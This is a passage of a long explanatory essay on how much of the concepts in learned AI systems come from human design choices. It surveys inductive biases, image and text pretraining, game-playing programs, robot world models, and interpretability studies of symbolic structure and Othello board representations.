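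Varying a learner's experience distinguishes a general bias from a hand-crafted boundary. A general bias affects how the learner turns experience into boundaries, so different experience produces different boundaries, whereas a hand-crafted boundary stays the same. Smoothness (similar inputs usually need similar outputs), simplicity (short descriptions are better) and locality (neighbouring pixels probably belong together) are general biases, and none of them refers to a particular concept.

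The distinction between the two is not entirely sharp, though. If the learner measures height on a logarithmic scale, the halfway point between 3 and 8 centimetres is √(3 × 8), or about 4.9, rather than 5.5. A step of 5.2 centimetres is therefore blocked on the logarithmic scale but passable on the linear one. The choice of scale moves the boundary, even though the engineer who made that choice may not have been thinking about kerbs.

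The developmental network has both very general and more specific built-in preferences. In DN-2, Weng and colleagues give every internal neuron a position in a three-dimensional space and place each new neuron beside the one with the most similar experience. Neighbouring neurons therefore detect similar features, a form of smoothness that would suit almost any task. Their model of the inner ear comes closer to a hand-crafted concept boundary. They kept information about the timing of sound waves because people rely on it to recognise consonants, which was a decision about speech even though it didn't draw a boundary between any two consonants.

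### The case for general biases

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that a single bias towards simplicity suits a very wide range of real problems. They measure the complexity of data by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Almost all random data are incompressible, and the chance that some program shortens a random string by 21 bits or more is less than one in a million. But they were able to use trained networks to compress the labels of most of the real datasets they tried.

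They also tested whether networks are biased towards simple patterns in data they weren't designed for. They took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements, rearranged the numbers into images, and trained networks built for photographs on them. The images showed nothing recognisable, but the networks still generalised much better than chance. In another test, language models were biased towards simple number sequences even before training, when their weights were random. So the bias comes at least partly from the network's design, and that design doesn't have to be specific to the subject of the data.

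Evolution is another possible source of bias. The philosopher W. V. Quine suggested that people are born with a sense of which things are alike, and that natural selection favoured the versions that led to good predictions. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that selection can't create a bias from nothing. In their toy model, each creature computes a fixed function, and each day only the creatures that give the right answer survive. If the first generation contains every function equally often, those that survive three days do no better than chance on the fourth. Real chemistry doesn't start from an even mixture, because molecules form simple computing devices more often than complicated ones. If that is right, the original bias came from physics, with no designer involved.

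In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, describes how researchers repeatedly built their own understanding of chess, Go, speech or vision into their programs, and how general methods that could use more computing power overtook them. He concludes that "building in how we think we think", a phrase Ebtekar and colleagues quote, eventually fails. In image recognition, for example, networks with only a few general assumptions, such as locality, replaced features that people had designed. Methods with even weaker built-in structure have since largely replaced those networks.

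Sutton's lesson is a strong argument against hand-crafted concepts where data and computing power are plentiful, but a weaker one where they aren't. Ebtekar and colleagues prove a theorem that helps explain why. It concerns an ideal learner that favours short programs and has all the available background information. No computer could run this learner, but it serves as a standard. Another predictor can beat it by at most the amount of extra information that predictor already contains about the data, plus a fixed constant. A correct hand-written rule is such information, so it can help a lot at first, but its total advantage is limited however long the learner runs.

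The world may also contain divisions that many different learners would find. Philosophers call the resulting groups natural kinds, and chemical elements are the standard example. Gold atoms have 79 protons and platinum atoms have 78, with nothing in between. The two metals also differ in colour, density and melting point, so a machine that sorted samples by any of these properties would form the same two groups.

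Where such gaps exist, the exact bias matters much less. If no pavement had a step between 3 and 8 centimetres, a boundary at 4.9 would give the same answers as one at 5.5. This view also predicts that separately trained networks will form similar representations, and researchers can measure how similar they are.

Natural divisions in the world can also explain how a machine might acquire the concept of an object. *On the Intrinsic Limits to Representationally-Adaptive Machine-Learning* (Windridge, 2015) describes a robot that moves at random and finds that certain patches of pixels travel together. It can then describe a scene by listing objects and their positions, which is far shorter than listing pixels. With 76,800 pixels, there are about 2.7 × 10²⁴ ways to position five objects, compared with 256⁷⁶⁸⁰⁰ possible images. A later concept such as "container" would likewise be worth adding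 if it made the robot's possible actions simpler to describe.

### What general biases leave open

Simplicity is a less definite guide than it sounds. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) points out that any predictor has a simplicity bias under some way of measuring description length, so the contrary learner's answers would be simple in a suitable language. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) identifies a gap in the usual explanation of why neural networks generalise. Classical theorems show that a learner restricted to a small enough class of functions will probably do about as well on new data as on its training data. Modern networks can represent too many functions for these theorems to apply. Researchers therefore appeal to the simplicity of the function the network learns, but Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that connects this kind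 of simplicity to success on new data.

One way to fill the gap is to assume that the world is simple, which they find hard to accept as a general claim. Another is to assume that people organise and collect data in ways that leave simple patterns for machines to find. *The Geometry of Statistical Feature Learning in Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics* (2026) makes the related point that scientists and engineers rarely work on arbitrary problems. If so, some of the success of general biases depends on people's earlier choices of data and problems.

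A third possibility is that different fields need different biases. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite work by Damien Teney's group, which found that the simplicity bias of a common type of network is nearly ideal for classifying images but inadequate for some other tasks, such as learning from tables. This doesn't contradict the flight-delay experiment, where the networks only had to do better than chance.

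The more serious difficulty is that a difference can be important without being common or easy to describe. Windridge argues that efficiency is only one purpose a representation can serve, and that the best representation depends on the purpose. By Windridge's standard, a robot that only ever encountered one container would probably do better without the concept. By the same reasoning, the delivery robot would discard the concept of sheet glass, which made up 0.1% of its readings in the suburb. Compression measures only how many bits a distinction saves, so a collision with a bus shelter counts no more than a collision with a leaf.

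Weng and colleagues argue against fixed labels because the right labels change with the task. Their example is male and female voices, which a system for identifying speakers must distinguish and a system for recognising speech should treat alike. They propose letting the network compare the patterns directly, so that similar patterns get similar responses without anyone labelling them.

But a fixed measure of similarity has the same weakness as a fixed label. Suppose there are three recordings: a woman saying "ah", a man saying "ah" and the same man saying "oo". Let the similarity of two recordings be 1 point for the same vowel plus w points for the same voice:

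| Pair of recordings | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Woman's "ah" and man's "ah" | 1 |
| Man's "ah" and man's "oo" | w |
| Woman's "ah" and man's "oo" | 0 |

The system needs w to be less than 1 to recognise speech, so that the two recordings of "ah" are the closest pair, but more than 1 to identify the speaker, so that the man's two recordings are the closest. The recordings are the same in both tasks, so the system cannot learn the right value of w from recordings alone, however many it is given.

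The developmental network can avoid this problem because its internal neurons receive the motor pattern as well as the sound. One motor pattern could stand for "who is speaking?" and another for "what did they say?", so the same sound could activate different neurons. However, the network still needs a signal to indicate which task it is doing and whether it has done it correctly. That signal could come from a teacher, a reward or, in an animal, a need such as hunger.

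Windridge points out that a robot also can't learn the difference between its own basic commands from scratch. If a mechanic swapped the cables for "left" and "right", the robot could not tell the swap from a mirroring of the world. It has to take its commands as fixed and learn about everything else by using them, so the engineer who gave it two wheels chose its first distinctions.

But a goal or a set of motors is not a concept boundary. A designer can give the delivery robot a bumper and a penalty of 100 for every collision without thinking about glass. If the robot's camera picks up reflections, it would learn to distinguish glass from open ground after a few collisions, without a boundary supplied by the designer.

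This works less well for boundaries that exist only because people have agreed on them. In many countries the voting age is 18, but people don't look any different on the day they reach it. A machine could learn the boundary from a law book or from enough voting records, but not from looking at faces. Nobody has to write the number 18 into its internal states, but its data must include the results of a human decision.

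## Which human distinctions remain in today's learned systems

The voting age is one of many human distinctions that can reach a learned system. People choose the sensors, the units in which input arrives, the training data and labels, the objective or reward, the possible actions and the architecture. They also decide which of several trained networks to keep. Researchers have removed or weakened many of these choices, often one at a time, and their results give some idea of how much each one mattered.

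### Image labels

The best-known hand-made categories in machine learning are those of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that Fei-Fei Li's group released in 2009. The group took them from WordNet, a database of word meanings that Princeton researchers had been compiling by hand since the 1980s. They searched the web for pictures of each category and paid online workers to confirm the matches. Weng groups WordNet with Cyc as systems whose symbols a programmer must map by hand onto each new setting.

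The competition version of ImageNet has 1,000 categories, and a network trained on it has one output for each. About 120 are breeds of dog, but only three are kinds of people: a baseball player, a bridegroom and a scuba diver. Mistaking a Norfolk terrier for a Norwich terrier counts as much as mistaking it for a lorry, and there is no output for an ordinary pedestrian. The labels also affect what the lower layers learn. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, points out that horns are useful for recognising cows but don't help to tell cats from dogs.

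Self-supervised training replaces the labels with a task that a program can generate from the pictures alone. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, trained a network with 6.7 billion parameters this way at Meta. For each photograph, a program cuts out two large and eight small crops. Two copies of the network, the student and the teacher, process them. The student learns by gradient descent, and the teacher's weights are a slow-moving average of the student's. Each copy assigns a crop probabilities over about 256,000 unnamed groups. If the teacher gives group k the probability pₖ for one crop, and the student gives it qₖ for another crop of the same photograph, the loss is

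L = −Σ pₖ log qₖ

With only two groups and teacher probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the student's loss is 0.69 if it guesses evenly and 0.33, the minimum, if it matches the teacher exactly. Training reduces this loss, so a dog's ear and the whole dog end up in similar groups. A balancing step prevents the student and teacher from putting every picture in the same group. In a second task, the program hides patches of the picture from the student, which has to predict the teacher's output for each one. People chose the number of groups, but training determined what each group responds to.

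Siméoni and colleagues tested DINOv3 by freezing the network and training only a simple classifier on ImageNet's labels. It classified 88.4% of the validation images correctly. The best network trained on billions of labelled images scored 89.5%, under a slightly different procedure. On iNaturalist 2021, a test of plant and animal species, DINOv3 scored 89.8%, while the best network trained on images with text scored 87.0%. Training the network without labels therefore lowered accuracy by about one point on ImageNet and apparently not at all on species.

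But people still selected the pictures. The DINOv3 team started with about 17 billion public Instagram images and picked out a balanced subset, along with images similar to those in chosen research datasets. In shorter training runs, replacing the raw images with the selected mixture raised accuracy from 84.8% to 87.2% on ImageNet and from 70.1% to 87.0% at identifying species. A tenth of the training batches came from unlabelled ImageNet pictures, which were in ImageNet only because someone had searched for a WordNet category.

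The training objective also contains a judgement about what to ignore. Matching different crops teaches the network to give little weight to position and magnification, which suits naming a dog better than measuring a kerb. The hidden-patch task should preserve more local detail, but after about 200,000 steps the network got worse at outlining objects even as its classification kept improving. Siméoni and colleagues noticed the decline because they had test pictures with hand-drawn outlines, which rely on human categories. They addressed this without using labels, by adding a loss that keeps the similarities between patches close to those in an earlier version of the network. This raised the overlap with the outlines on one test from 50.3% to 55.7%.

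### Where to cut a text

Most language models receive text as tokens, chunks of a few letters each. The usual method of making them, byte-pair encoding, starts with single bytes, the small numbers in which computers store letters. It repeatedly merges the most common neighbouring pair until the vocabulary reaches a size that a person chose. Different text would produce different merges, so the boundaries aren't quite hand-crafted. But developers freeze them before they train the model, so training can't move an unhelpful boundary. The model also receives each token as a number that doesn't show its letters, so it has to memorise spellings.

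Hwang, Wang and Gu (2025), in *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling*, built H-Net, which learns its own chunks from bytes. A small network turns each byte into a list of numbers that depends on the text before it. A router then compares neighbouring lists and computes

p = ½ (1 − similarity)

where the similarity runs from −1 to 1. A new chunk starts wherever p is at least 0.5. A similarity of 0.8 gives p = 0.1 and no boundary, while −0.4 gives p = 0.7 and a boundary. Only the bytes that start a chunk go on to the large main network.

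A yes-or-no boundary has no slope for gradient descent to follow. H-Net therefore blends each chunk's output with the previous one. At a boundary with probability p = 0.6, the blend is 60% new output and 40% previous output. Small changes in p then change the prediction error, so training can adjust the boundaries.

People still decide roughly how many boundaries there should be. Without a target, the network might make every byte a chunk, or merge so many that it lost important information. If F is the share of bytes that start a chunk, G is the average p and N is the target chunk length, H-Net adds a small multiple of this penalty to its loss:

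N/(N − 1) × [(N − 1)FG + (1 − F)(1 − G)]

For N = 6 and F = G, the penalty is 1 when a sixth of the bytes start a chunk, 1.2 when none do, and 6 when all do. The network settled at slightly under five bytes per chunk.

Hwang and colleagues gave all their models the same amount of data and computing power. These are the results for the larger size:

| Method | English, average of seven tests | Chinese test | Prediction error on code (bits per byte) |
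|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tokens | 55.5% | 59.9% | 0.338 |
| A hand-written rule that cuts at spaces | 57.1% | 62.9% | 0.316 |
| Learned chunks, one level | 56.2% | | |
| Learned chunks, two levels | 58.2% | 66.3% | 0.316 |

The hand-written rule beat one level of learned chunks in English, but the one-level network had itself learned to cut mostly at spaces. Two levels did better, though they also changed the architecture, so the gain may not come entirely from learned boundaries. Learning helped most in Chinese, which has no spaces between words, and made almost no difference on code. On an English test converted to capitals, the two-level network scored 61.7% and the model with fixed tokens scored 43.0%.

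An ordinary network can also work without a built-in chunking mechanism. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Byte Language Models*, trained Transformers, the usual design for language models, directly on bytes. When these models copied a string of words, the middle layers repeatedly drew on a few positions near the ends of words, even when there were no spaces between them. The researchers then restricted seven of one model's 28 layers to averages over short stretches of text, and performance stayed close to normal without retraining.

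The byte models predicted text better than fixed-token models of the same size, but worse than fixed-token models that used the same amount of computation. The main benefit of tokens here seems to be that they save computation. The fixed-token models were much worse at manipulating letters and words, scoring 76.4% on one test where a byte model of the same size scored 99.6%.

*Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training* (2026) raises another possibility, that token boundaries help because they line up with units of human meaning. A tokeniser's influence can persist after it is removed. *SOMBRERO* (2026) describes Bolmo, a system that converts a trained token-based model into a byte-level one by having the new model imitate the original. The new model presumably keeps some of the original's distinctions.

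### Text that people wrote

Language models are hard to classify by whether their concepts are hand-crafted or learned. Nobody codes the concepts by hand, but the training text already contains the distinctions people make between them. During training, gradient descent adjusts the model to give a higher probability to the token that actually comes next in that text. To predict "kerb" in some sentences and "pole" in others, the model has to distinguish the situations in which people use each word.

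Räz discusses research by Noga Zaslavsky's group on languages that divide the same colour chart into different numbers of named categories. A model trained on only one of these languages would probably learn that language's division, even though a camera records the same light wherever the language is spoken.

Under the earlier test, a boundary is hand-crafted if it stays the same when experience changes. By this test, a language model's concepts are learned, since different text would produce different concepts. But the text comes from people, who use symbols themselves. Weng's definition of "emergent" doesn't settle the matter, because it rules out handcrafted boundaries and also requires interaction with the world through sensors and effectors.

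Weng also objects to training on any fixed collection of data. What an agent senses next depends on what it does, as when turning your head changes what you see, and a fixed dataset can't respond to the learner's actions. A language model learning from old conversations gets no replies to its own sentences. Developers partly address this with later training, in which the model writes answers and people or programs score them, though human scores bring in more human distinctions.

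Brittleness depends less on who first drew a distinction than on how many distinctions the training text leaves out. Millions of writers have mentioned far more than Cyc's staff could enter, including accidents with glass doors, so a language model depends much less on one designer's foresight. It could still miss differences that people seldom describe, such as how a loose paving slab moves under a wheel.

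The contribution of human text is hard to measure because there is no comparable supply of text from a non-human source. The agents that Ochiai and colleagues trained come closest to providing one, but matching photographs with invented token sequences is very different from answering questions.

### From AlphaGo to MuZero

Games make it easier to remove human data, because a program can generate its own experience by playing itself. DeepMind, Google's AI company, removed human data in stages.

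AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016, first learned to predict moves from about 30 million positions in human games and then improved by playing itself. Its input included features people had designed, such as the number of empty points next to a group of stones.

AlphaGo Zero dropped the human games and most of these features in 2017. It was given the rules and the positions of the stones, and it started by playing at random. After three days of training it beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to 0. It also had a better network, so that result doesn't show how much the human games mattered. DeepMind tested this more directly by training the same kind of network on human games. That network predicted professionals' moves better, but the self-taught program overtook it in playing strength within a day.

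AlphaZero extended the method to chess and the Japanese game shogi. It won 155 games and lost 6 in a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, then a leading chess program with hand-designed scoring. AlphaZero still needed each game's rules, because it looked ahead by computing the exact position after each possible move.

MuZero (2019) learned to look ahead without them, using three functions:

- s₀ = h(observations) turns what the program observes into an internal state.
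- (r, s′) = g(s, a) predicts the reward and the next internal state after action a.
- (p, v) = f(s) suggests moves and estimates the eventual result.

Training adjusts all three together so that the network predicts rewards, moves and results accurately. The state s does not have to describe the board. Two positions can share a state if the best play and the result are the same for both, so training encourages the network to merge exactly the situations it can safely treat alike.

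MuZero searches without being given the game's rules, yet it matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and did slightly better at Go. Dropping the rules also made the method much more widely useful. MuZero learned 57 Atari video games from the screen, where AlphaZero would have had no rules to search with.

People still supplied the list of possible actions. In board games, they also supplied the legal moves in the current position and represented the board as discrete symbols. They defined the reward too. In Go, a win by half a point counts the same as a win by fifty, so training did little to make the programs distinguish between them.

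### A robot's camera, commands and goals

People still choose how robots sense and act, even though robots don't receive their surroundings as symbols. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) first trained a network on more than a million hours of unlabeled internet video. A program hid parts of each clip, and the network had to predict its own internal representation of the missing parts. Predicting representations rather than pixels lets the network ignore details it can't foresee, such as the position of every leaf on a tree.

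The researchers then froze this network and trained a second one, V-JEPA 2-AC, on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm under human control. Given the current image and an action, it predicts the representation of the next image. A person supplies a picture of the goal. To plan, the program samples 800 possible actions, keeps those whose predicted result is closest to the goal picture, and samples again around them. After ten rounds it carries out the chosen action and repeats the process from the new image. Each action takes about 16 seconds to plan.

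Assran and colleagues compared the system with Octo, a network trained to imitate human demonstrations. They ran ten trials per task in each of two labs that were not in the training data:

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
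| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

The robot did better at picking up and placing the box than at just grasping it, which is odd because the first task includes the second. One possible reason is that people did some of the planning for the first task by giving the robot three goal images and a schedule for switching between them, while for grasping they gave it only one image.

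People also defined each action as seven numbers: three for position, three for orientation and one for the gripper. They tried several camera positions before finding one that worked. The robot's base was often outside the picture, so the image alone didn't show which way a command would move the arm. The same image could therefore require different commands, a form of aliasing caused by where people placed the camera.

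*RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) relaxes several of these choices. Its network accepts different numbers of cameras and different kinds of robot, and it plans towards a single goal picture, even for tasks with several stages. It needed 6,692 hours of robot data from 12 platforms, over 100 times as much as V-JEPA 2-AC had. Larger versions of the network succeeded more often on a real arm, and only those with at least 2 billion parameters reliably kept the gripper closed after grasping. The system still receives a label for each robot and camera type, and people defined its 26 sets of commands.

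A robot can also learn which intermediate goals are useful. In tests on a real arm, *Recursive Self-Models for Efficient and Long-Horizon JEPA Planning* (2026) gave every planner the same V-JEPA 2-AC network, 180 further demonstrations and 360 practice runs. The original planner succeeded in 24 of 120 trials. A planner that used its practice runs to learn which intermediate goals it could reach succeeded in 64. On one task, where a cup blocked a drawer, the original planner got stuck in most trials, probably because moving the cup doesn't immediately make the scene look more like the goal. The planner that had learned intermediate goals moved the cup first and succeeded in 12 of 20 trials, compared with 3 for the original.

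Putting a human distinction back sometimes helps. *Slot-JEPA* (2026) builds the assumption that scenes consist of objects into the network's architecture, but doesn't specify which objects. It succeeded in 86.1% of robot-arm planning tests, compared with 35.2% for a newer version of V-JEPA 2. Changing only the predictor raised the V-JEPA 2 system's score to 58.3%, so at most 28 of the 51 extra points came from the object structure. By the earlier standard, the assumption of objects is a general bias, since experience still determines where one object ends and another begins.

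### Choosing which network to keep

The last human choice, made after training, is which network to keep. Networks that start with different random weights can fit the training data equally well and still draw different boundaries on other inputs. Suppose two versions of the delivery robot's network do equally well on ordinary pavement, but only one separates glass from air. If the engineers' test route passes a glass bus shelter, they will keep that version, and so choose a distinction that none of them wrote.

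Researchers train many networks and report the one with the lowest error, often saying nothing about the rest. Weng calls this "post-selection" and argues that it makes published results misleading. If a network has ten settings and researchers try three values of each, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations. With 20 random starts for each, that makes about 1.2 million networks. Weng compares the practice to a teacher who reports only the luckiest student's result in a mock exam.

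Suppose 20 networks all have a true error rate of 20%, and researchers test each on 1,000 pictures. Chance alone gives the measured rates a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points. If the networks' mistakes are independent, the lowest measured rate will average about 17.6%, although the network that achieves it is no better than the others. With 50,000 pictures, the lowest rate would average about 19.7%.

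Researchers usually guard against this by dividing the data into three parts. They train on the first, choose a network on the second (the validation set), and measure only the chosen network on the third (the test set). The test pictures played no part in the choice, so the lucky network has no advantage on them. In the example, its test error would average 20% again. This prevents inflated scores, provided that researchers keep the test set out of the selection and report the test result.

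Weng also objects to selection on validation data, because readers still can't see how much the discarded networks varied or the resources used to train them. This is a reasonable complaint about reporting, but it doesn't make the test score wrong. Weng wants researchers to publish the average and spread across all the networks they trained, and to count the errors a system makes throughout its "life", including while it is learning.

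Test sets also become less reliable when many groups use them for years. To check for this, other researchers collected a second set of ImageNet pictures, called ImageNet-V2. Siméoni and colleagues list scores for twelve networks, including DINOv3. All twelve score 6.3 to 9.5 points lower on the new pictures, but their ranking barely changes. Harder pictures may account for part of the drop. If the original ranking had been mostly luck, it would probably have changed much more. However, similar pictures can't show how well the networks would work in a different environment.

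Weng argues that developmental networks don't need post-selection, since their random starting weights have little or no effect on the finished network. But somebody still has to choose settings such as the growth threshold, which determined whether the robot in the earlier example with two light sensors could learn to stop. An engineer who tried several thresholds and kept the best one would be doing the post-selection Weng objects to.

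The main systems divide up as follows:

| System | What it learned | What people fixed |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classifier | Internal features | 1,000 categories, the label on each picture |
| DINOv3 | Internal features, the content of its unnamed groups | Picture selection, cropping, number of groups, the later repair to the objective |
| Language model with fixed tokens | Internal features, how to predict text | Tokeniser settings, choice of texts; writers supplied the categories in them |
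| H-Net | The same, plus where to cut the text | Target chunk length, number of levels, choice of texts |
| AlphaGo | Move choice, position scoring | Human games, board features, rules, reward |
| AlphaZero | Move choice and scoring, from its own games | Rules, board format, reward |
| MuZero | The same, plus a model of what its actions lead to | List of actions, legal moves in the current position, reward |
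| V-JEPA 2-AC | Video features, the effects of its actions | Video selection, camera position, seven-number commands, goal pictures |
| RoboJEPA | The effects of actions on 12 robot platforms | Pre-trained vision network, 26 sets of commands, robot and camera labels, one goal picture per task |

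## What concepts form inside trained networks

In nearly all of these systems, training determined the internal features. Researchers have since examined many trained networks to find out what features they learned, whether those features combine as symbols do, and whether they match the categories people use or the structure of the world.

### Who chases whom

In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks were poor models of the mind because they lacked combinable structure. Anyone who understands "dogs chase cats" also understands "cats chase dogs". A symbolic system that can represent one sentence can represent the other, because it builds both from the same parts by the same rule, while a network might learn only one. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) describe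 two common replies: that specialised networks can be more systematic than Fodor and Pylyshyn claimed, and that people can be less so.

Suppose a network represents "cats" as (1, 2) and "dogs" as (3, 1), and represents a sentence by adding up the vectors for its words. "Cats" and "dogs" add up to (4, 3) in either order, and "chase" adds the same amount each time. "Cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" therefore share one code despite their different meanings, which is another example of aliasing.

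The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky published a solution in 1990, the tensor product representation. It pairs each word, or "filler", with a "role" such as subject or object, and gives the roles lists of numbers too. Let the subject role be (1, 1) and the object role (1, −1). Multiplying each number in the filler by each number in the role gives a small grid, and adding the grids gives the code for the sentence. In this table, a semicolon separates the two rows of a grid:

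| Sentence | Subject grid | Object grid | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats chase dogs | (1, 1; 2, 2) | (3, −3; 1, −1) | (4, −2; 3, 1) |
| Dogs chase cats | (3, 3; 1, 1) | (1, −1; 2, −2) | (4, 2; 3, −1) |

The sums now differ, and the words can be recovered. Multiplying each row of the first sentence's sum by the subject role, adding the products, and halving the total gives the sentence's subject. The top row gives (4 − 2)/2 = 1 and the bottom row gives (3 + 1)/2 = 2, so the subject is (1, 2), or "cats". The same steps with the object role give (3, 1), or "dogs".

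Engineers who build vector-symbolic architectures choose lists like these by hand. Smolensky also suggested that networks might learn such codes, but thought the learning methods of 1990 were too weak.

### Replacing a network's encodings with an equation

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, a group that includes Smolensky, tested whether ordinary networks now do this. Their method, DISCOVER, starts with the list of numbers E that a trained network computes for each input. The researchers fit an equation to these lists:

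E ≈ W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

Here each f is a filler, each r is its role, and ⊗ is the multiplication in the table. W stretches and rotates the result, and b shifts it. The researchers then replace E with the equation's output and check whether the rest of the network still gives the right answer.

A person has to propose the roles. In the list Q, M, Z, the role of M could be its position from the left, its position from the right, both, or "between Q and Z". As a control, the researchers gave every letter the same role, so the equation recorded which letters were present but not their order.

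They first tried small networks that copied, reversed or interleaved lists of up to six letters, training ten copies of each of four network designs for each task. With positions counted from both ends, the equation led to the right output 97.3% of the time in the worst of the twelve combinations of task and design, and more than 99% of the time in the others. The control did badly. Roles based on neighbouring letters also did worse, although there were 729 of them and only 21 two-ended positions, so having more numbers to adjust doesn't explain the success of two-ended positions. The control worked well for networks trained to sort letters alphabetically, a task in which the original order is irrelevant.

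McCoy and colleagues next tested seven language models with openly available weights, including versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen and GPT-OSS. They studied each model's encoding of the full stop at the end of a sentence or list, because by then the model has read all of it. They trained a separate network to reconstruct the words from this encoding, then gave it the encoding computed from the equation instead. For sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", the network reconstructed the words without mistakes from either encoding. For sentences with more varied grammar, positions worked better in the equation than grammatical roles, so the full stop's encoding seems to reflect word order more than syntax.

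Oddly, the separate network could often reconstruct more sentences from the equation's encodings than from the model's own. In the middle layer of GPT-OSS, it reconstructed 96% of the complex sentences from the equation's encodings and 71% from the model's. McCoy and colleagues think that the model follows the structure imperfectly and that the equation removes the noise.

Since a new network did the reading, these results don't show that the language models use the structure themselves. The researchers therefore ran a more demanding test on GPT-OSS alone, which took more than 3,000 hours of computing on graphics chips. It covered four domains:

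- **Arithmetic:** working out expressions such as 7 + −6 × 3.
- **Logic:** choosing a conclusion that follows from two premises.
- **Code:** predicting the output of a short Python program.
- **Language:** rewriting a sentence in the passive, in the present tense or as a question.

In all 25 layers, researchers replaced the model's encoding of every part of the input that varied between examples. With roles designed for each task, accuracy stayed within about 2.4 percentage points of the original model's, which was 76% for logic, 94% for passives and above 96% for the other tasks. Equations that put only one word's information into each encoding did worse, so each encoding probably also carries information about earlier words.

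### Editing one part of a thought

If the parts are real, changing one of them should change the answer in a predictable way. McCoy and colleagues took the model's encodings, subtracted the equation's term for one filler and role, and added the term for another. For instance, −2 + 3 × −4 equals −14, and changing the 3 to an 8 inside the model should change its answer to −34. Edits of this kind worked 97.8% of the time. Moving an adjective, so that the model treated "the economists stopped the polite tourists" as "the polite economists stopped the tourists", worked 98.0% of the time. Moving a longer phrase, such as "near the gardener", worked 89.2% of the time. The average success rate over 31 kinds of edit was 90.3%.

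Editing a word's own encodings was usually enough to change that word. Moving a word worked much less well unless the researchers also edited the encodings of other words, so the model seems to spread information about structure across the sentence.

The equation might still have stored "dogs as subject" and "dogs as object" as two unrelated items. To test this, some pairs were left out when fitting the equation. For example, the fitting data never had C in third place, although the network's data did. If the pairs were unrelated, the best strategy for three left-out letters would be to guess which went in which of the three empty places, which succeeds one time in 3! = 6. The equation did much better than guessing in most cases. The exceptions were a Transformer trained to interleave letters, and GPT-OSS doing arithmetic.

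McCoy and colleagues acknowledge several limits. A detailed set of roles can fit a network that actually uses a simpler set. The equation describes the encodings but doesn't explain how the network computes them. They tested only tasks that a short program could solve. About one edit in ten failed, so they conclude that the networks only approximate symbol systems. A network with combinable structure for familiar combinations may still fail on new ones, so this needs separate behavioural tests.

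McCoy and colleagues use "symbolic" to mean this structure, however it arose. Nobody hand-crafted the encodings, so a representation can combine its parts as symbols do without being symbolic in Weng's sense.

Griffiths, McCoy and colleagues reach a similar view from how networks behave. For example, about 67% of the sentences that the 2019 model GPT-2 generated had a grammatical structure that no sentence in its training data shared. They think symbols still describe the problems that minds and networks have to solve, while networks better describe the processing.

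But they caution that these networks usually learn from data that symbolic systems produced, such as language, mathematics and code. Even McCoy's small networks learned from lists that a program had generated. It's therefore unclear whether a robot with only a camera and wheels would develop the same structure. People grow up surrounded by symbols too, but they learn a language from roughly 10 million to 100 million words, while large language models train on trillions.

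### A board that nobody described

Board games let researchers compare a network's concepts with a known board position. In 2022 Kenneth Li's group trained a Transformer on the moves of 20 million games of Othello, in which two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. The network had to predict which moves could come next. Its input contained only the names of squares, such as D3, without the rules or any indication that there was a board.

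The researchers then used probes to look for the board inside the network. A probe is a small classifier that tries to predict some fact, such as whether D4 is empty, from a network's internal numbers. Li's group found that the network did represent the state of the board. In 2023 Neel Nanda's group showed that a weighted sum was enough to read each square, if the probe sorted discs into "current player's" and "opponent's" rather than black and white. Such probes are about 99% accurate.

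A network trained to predict Othello moves can learn to classify discs by whether they belong to the player about to move, rather than by colour, the obvious human distinction. Ownership is more useful to the network because it predicts moves for both sides in turn, and which moves are legal depends on where each player's discs are.

In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) found tensor products here too. Three possible contents for each of 64 squares require 192 separate weighted sums. Lee and colleagues instead built a probe from shared codes for squares and contents, which was just as accurate with 56,582 adjustable numbers instead of 98,304. When they changed a disc on the network's internal board, its predicted moves changed to suit the new position with almost no errors, which shows that the network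 uses this board to choose moves.

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis that found the network updates the board using a large collection of narrow rules rather than the general rules a person would learn. One rule applies only when a player has just moved to A4 and discs are already on B4 and C4.

A successful probe shows only that information is present in a form the probe can read. The delivery robot's network might carry the colour of the paving through several layers, and a probe could find it, even if colour never affects whether the robot stops. Editing the information, as Lee and colleagues did, is a better test of whether the network uses it. Failing to find information with a probe is also only weak evidence that it is absent, because the researcher may have chosen the wrong labels, as with black and white.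 Since people write the labels, an ordinary probe can't find a concept that nobody thought to look for. DISCOVER has the same limitation with its roles.

### A map of Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) judged networks by the sequences they allow rather than by probes. The researchers trained Transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, covering 4,580 intersections. The networks' predicted next turn was legal nearly 100% of the time.

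That may not be knowledge of the map. Suppose players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000, and a move is illegal only if the column is full. A program that picks columns at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions without recording anything about the board.

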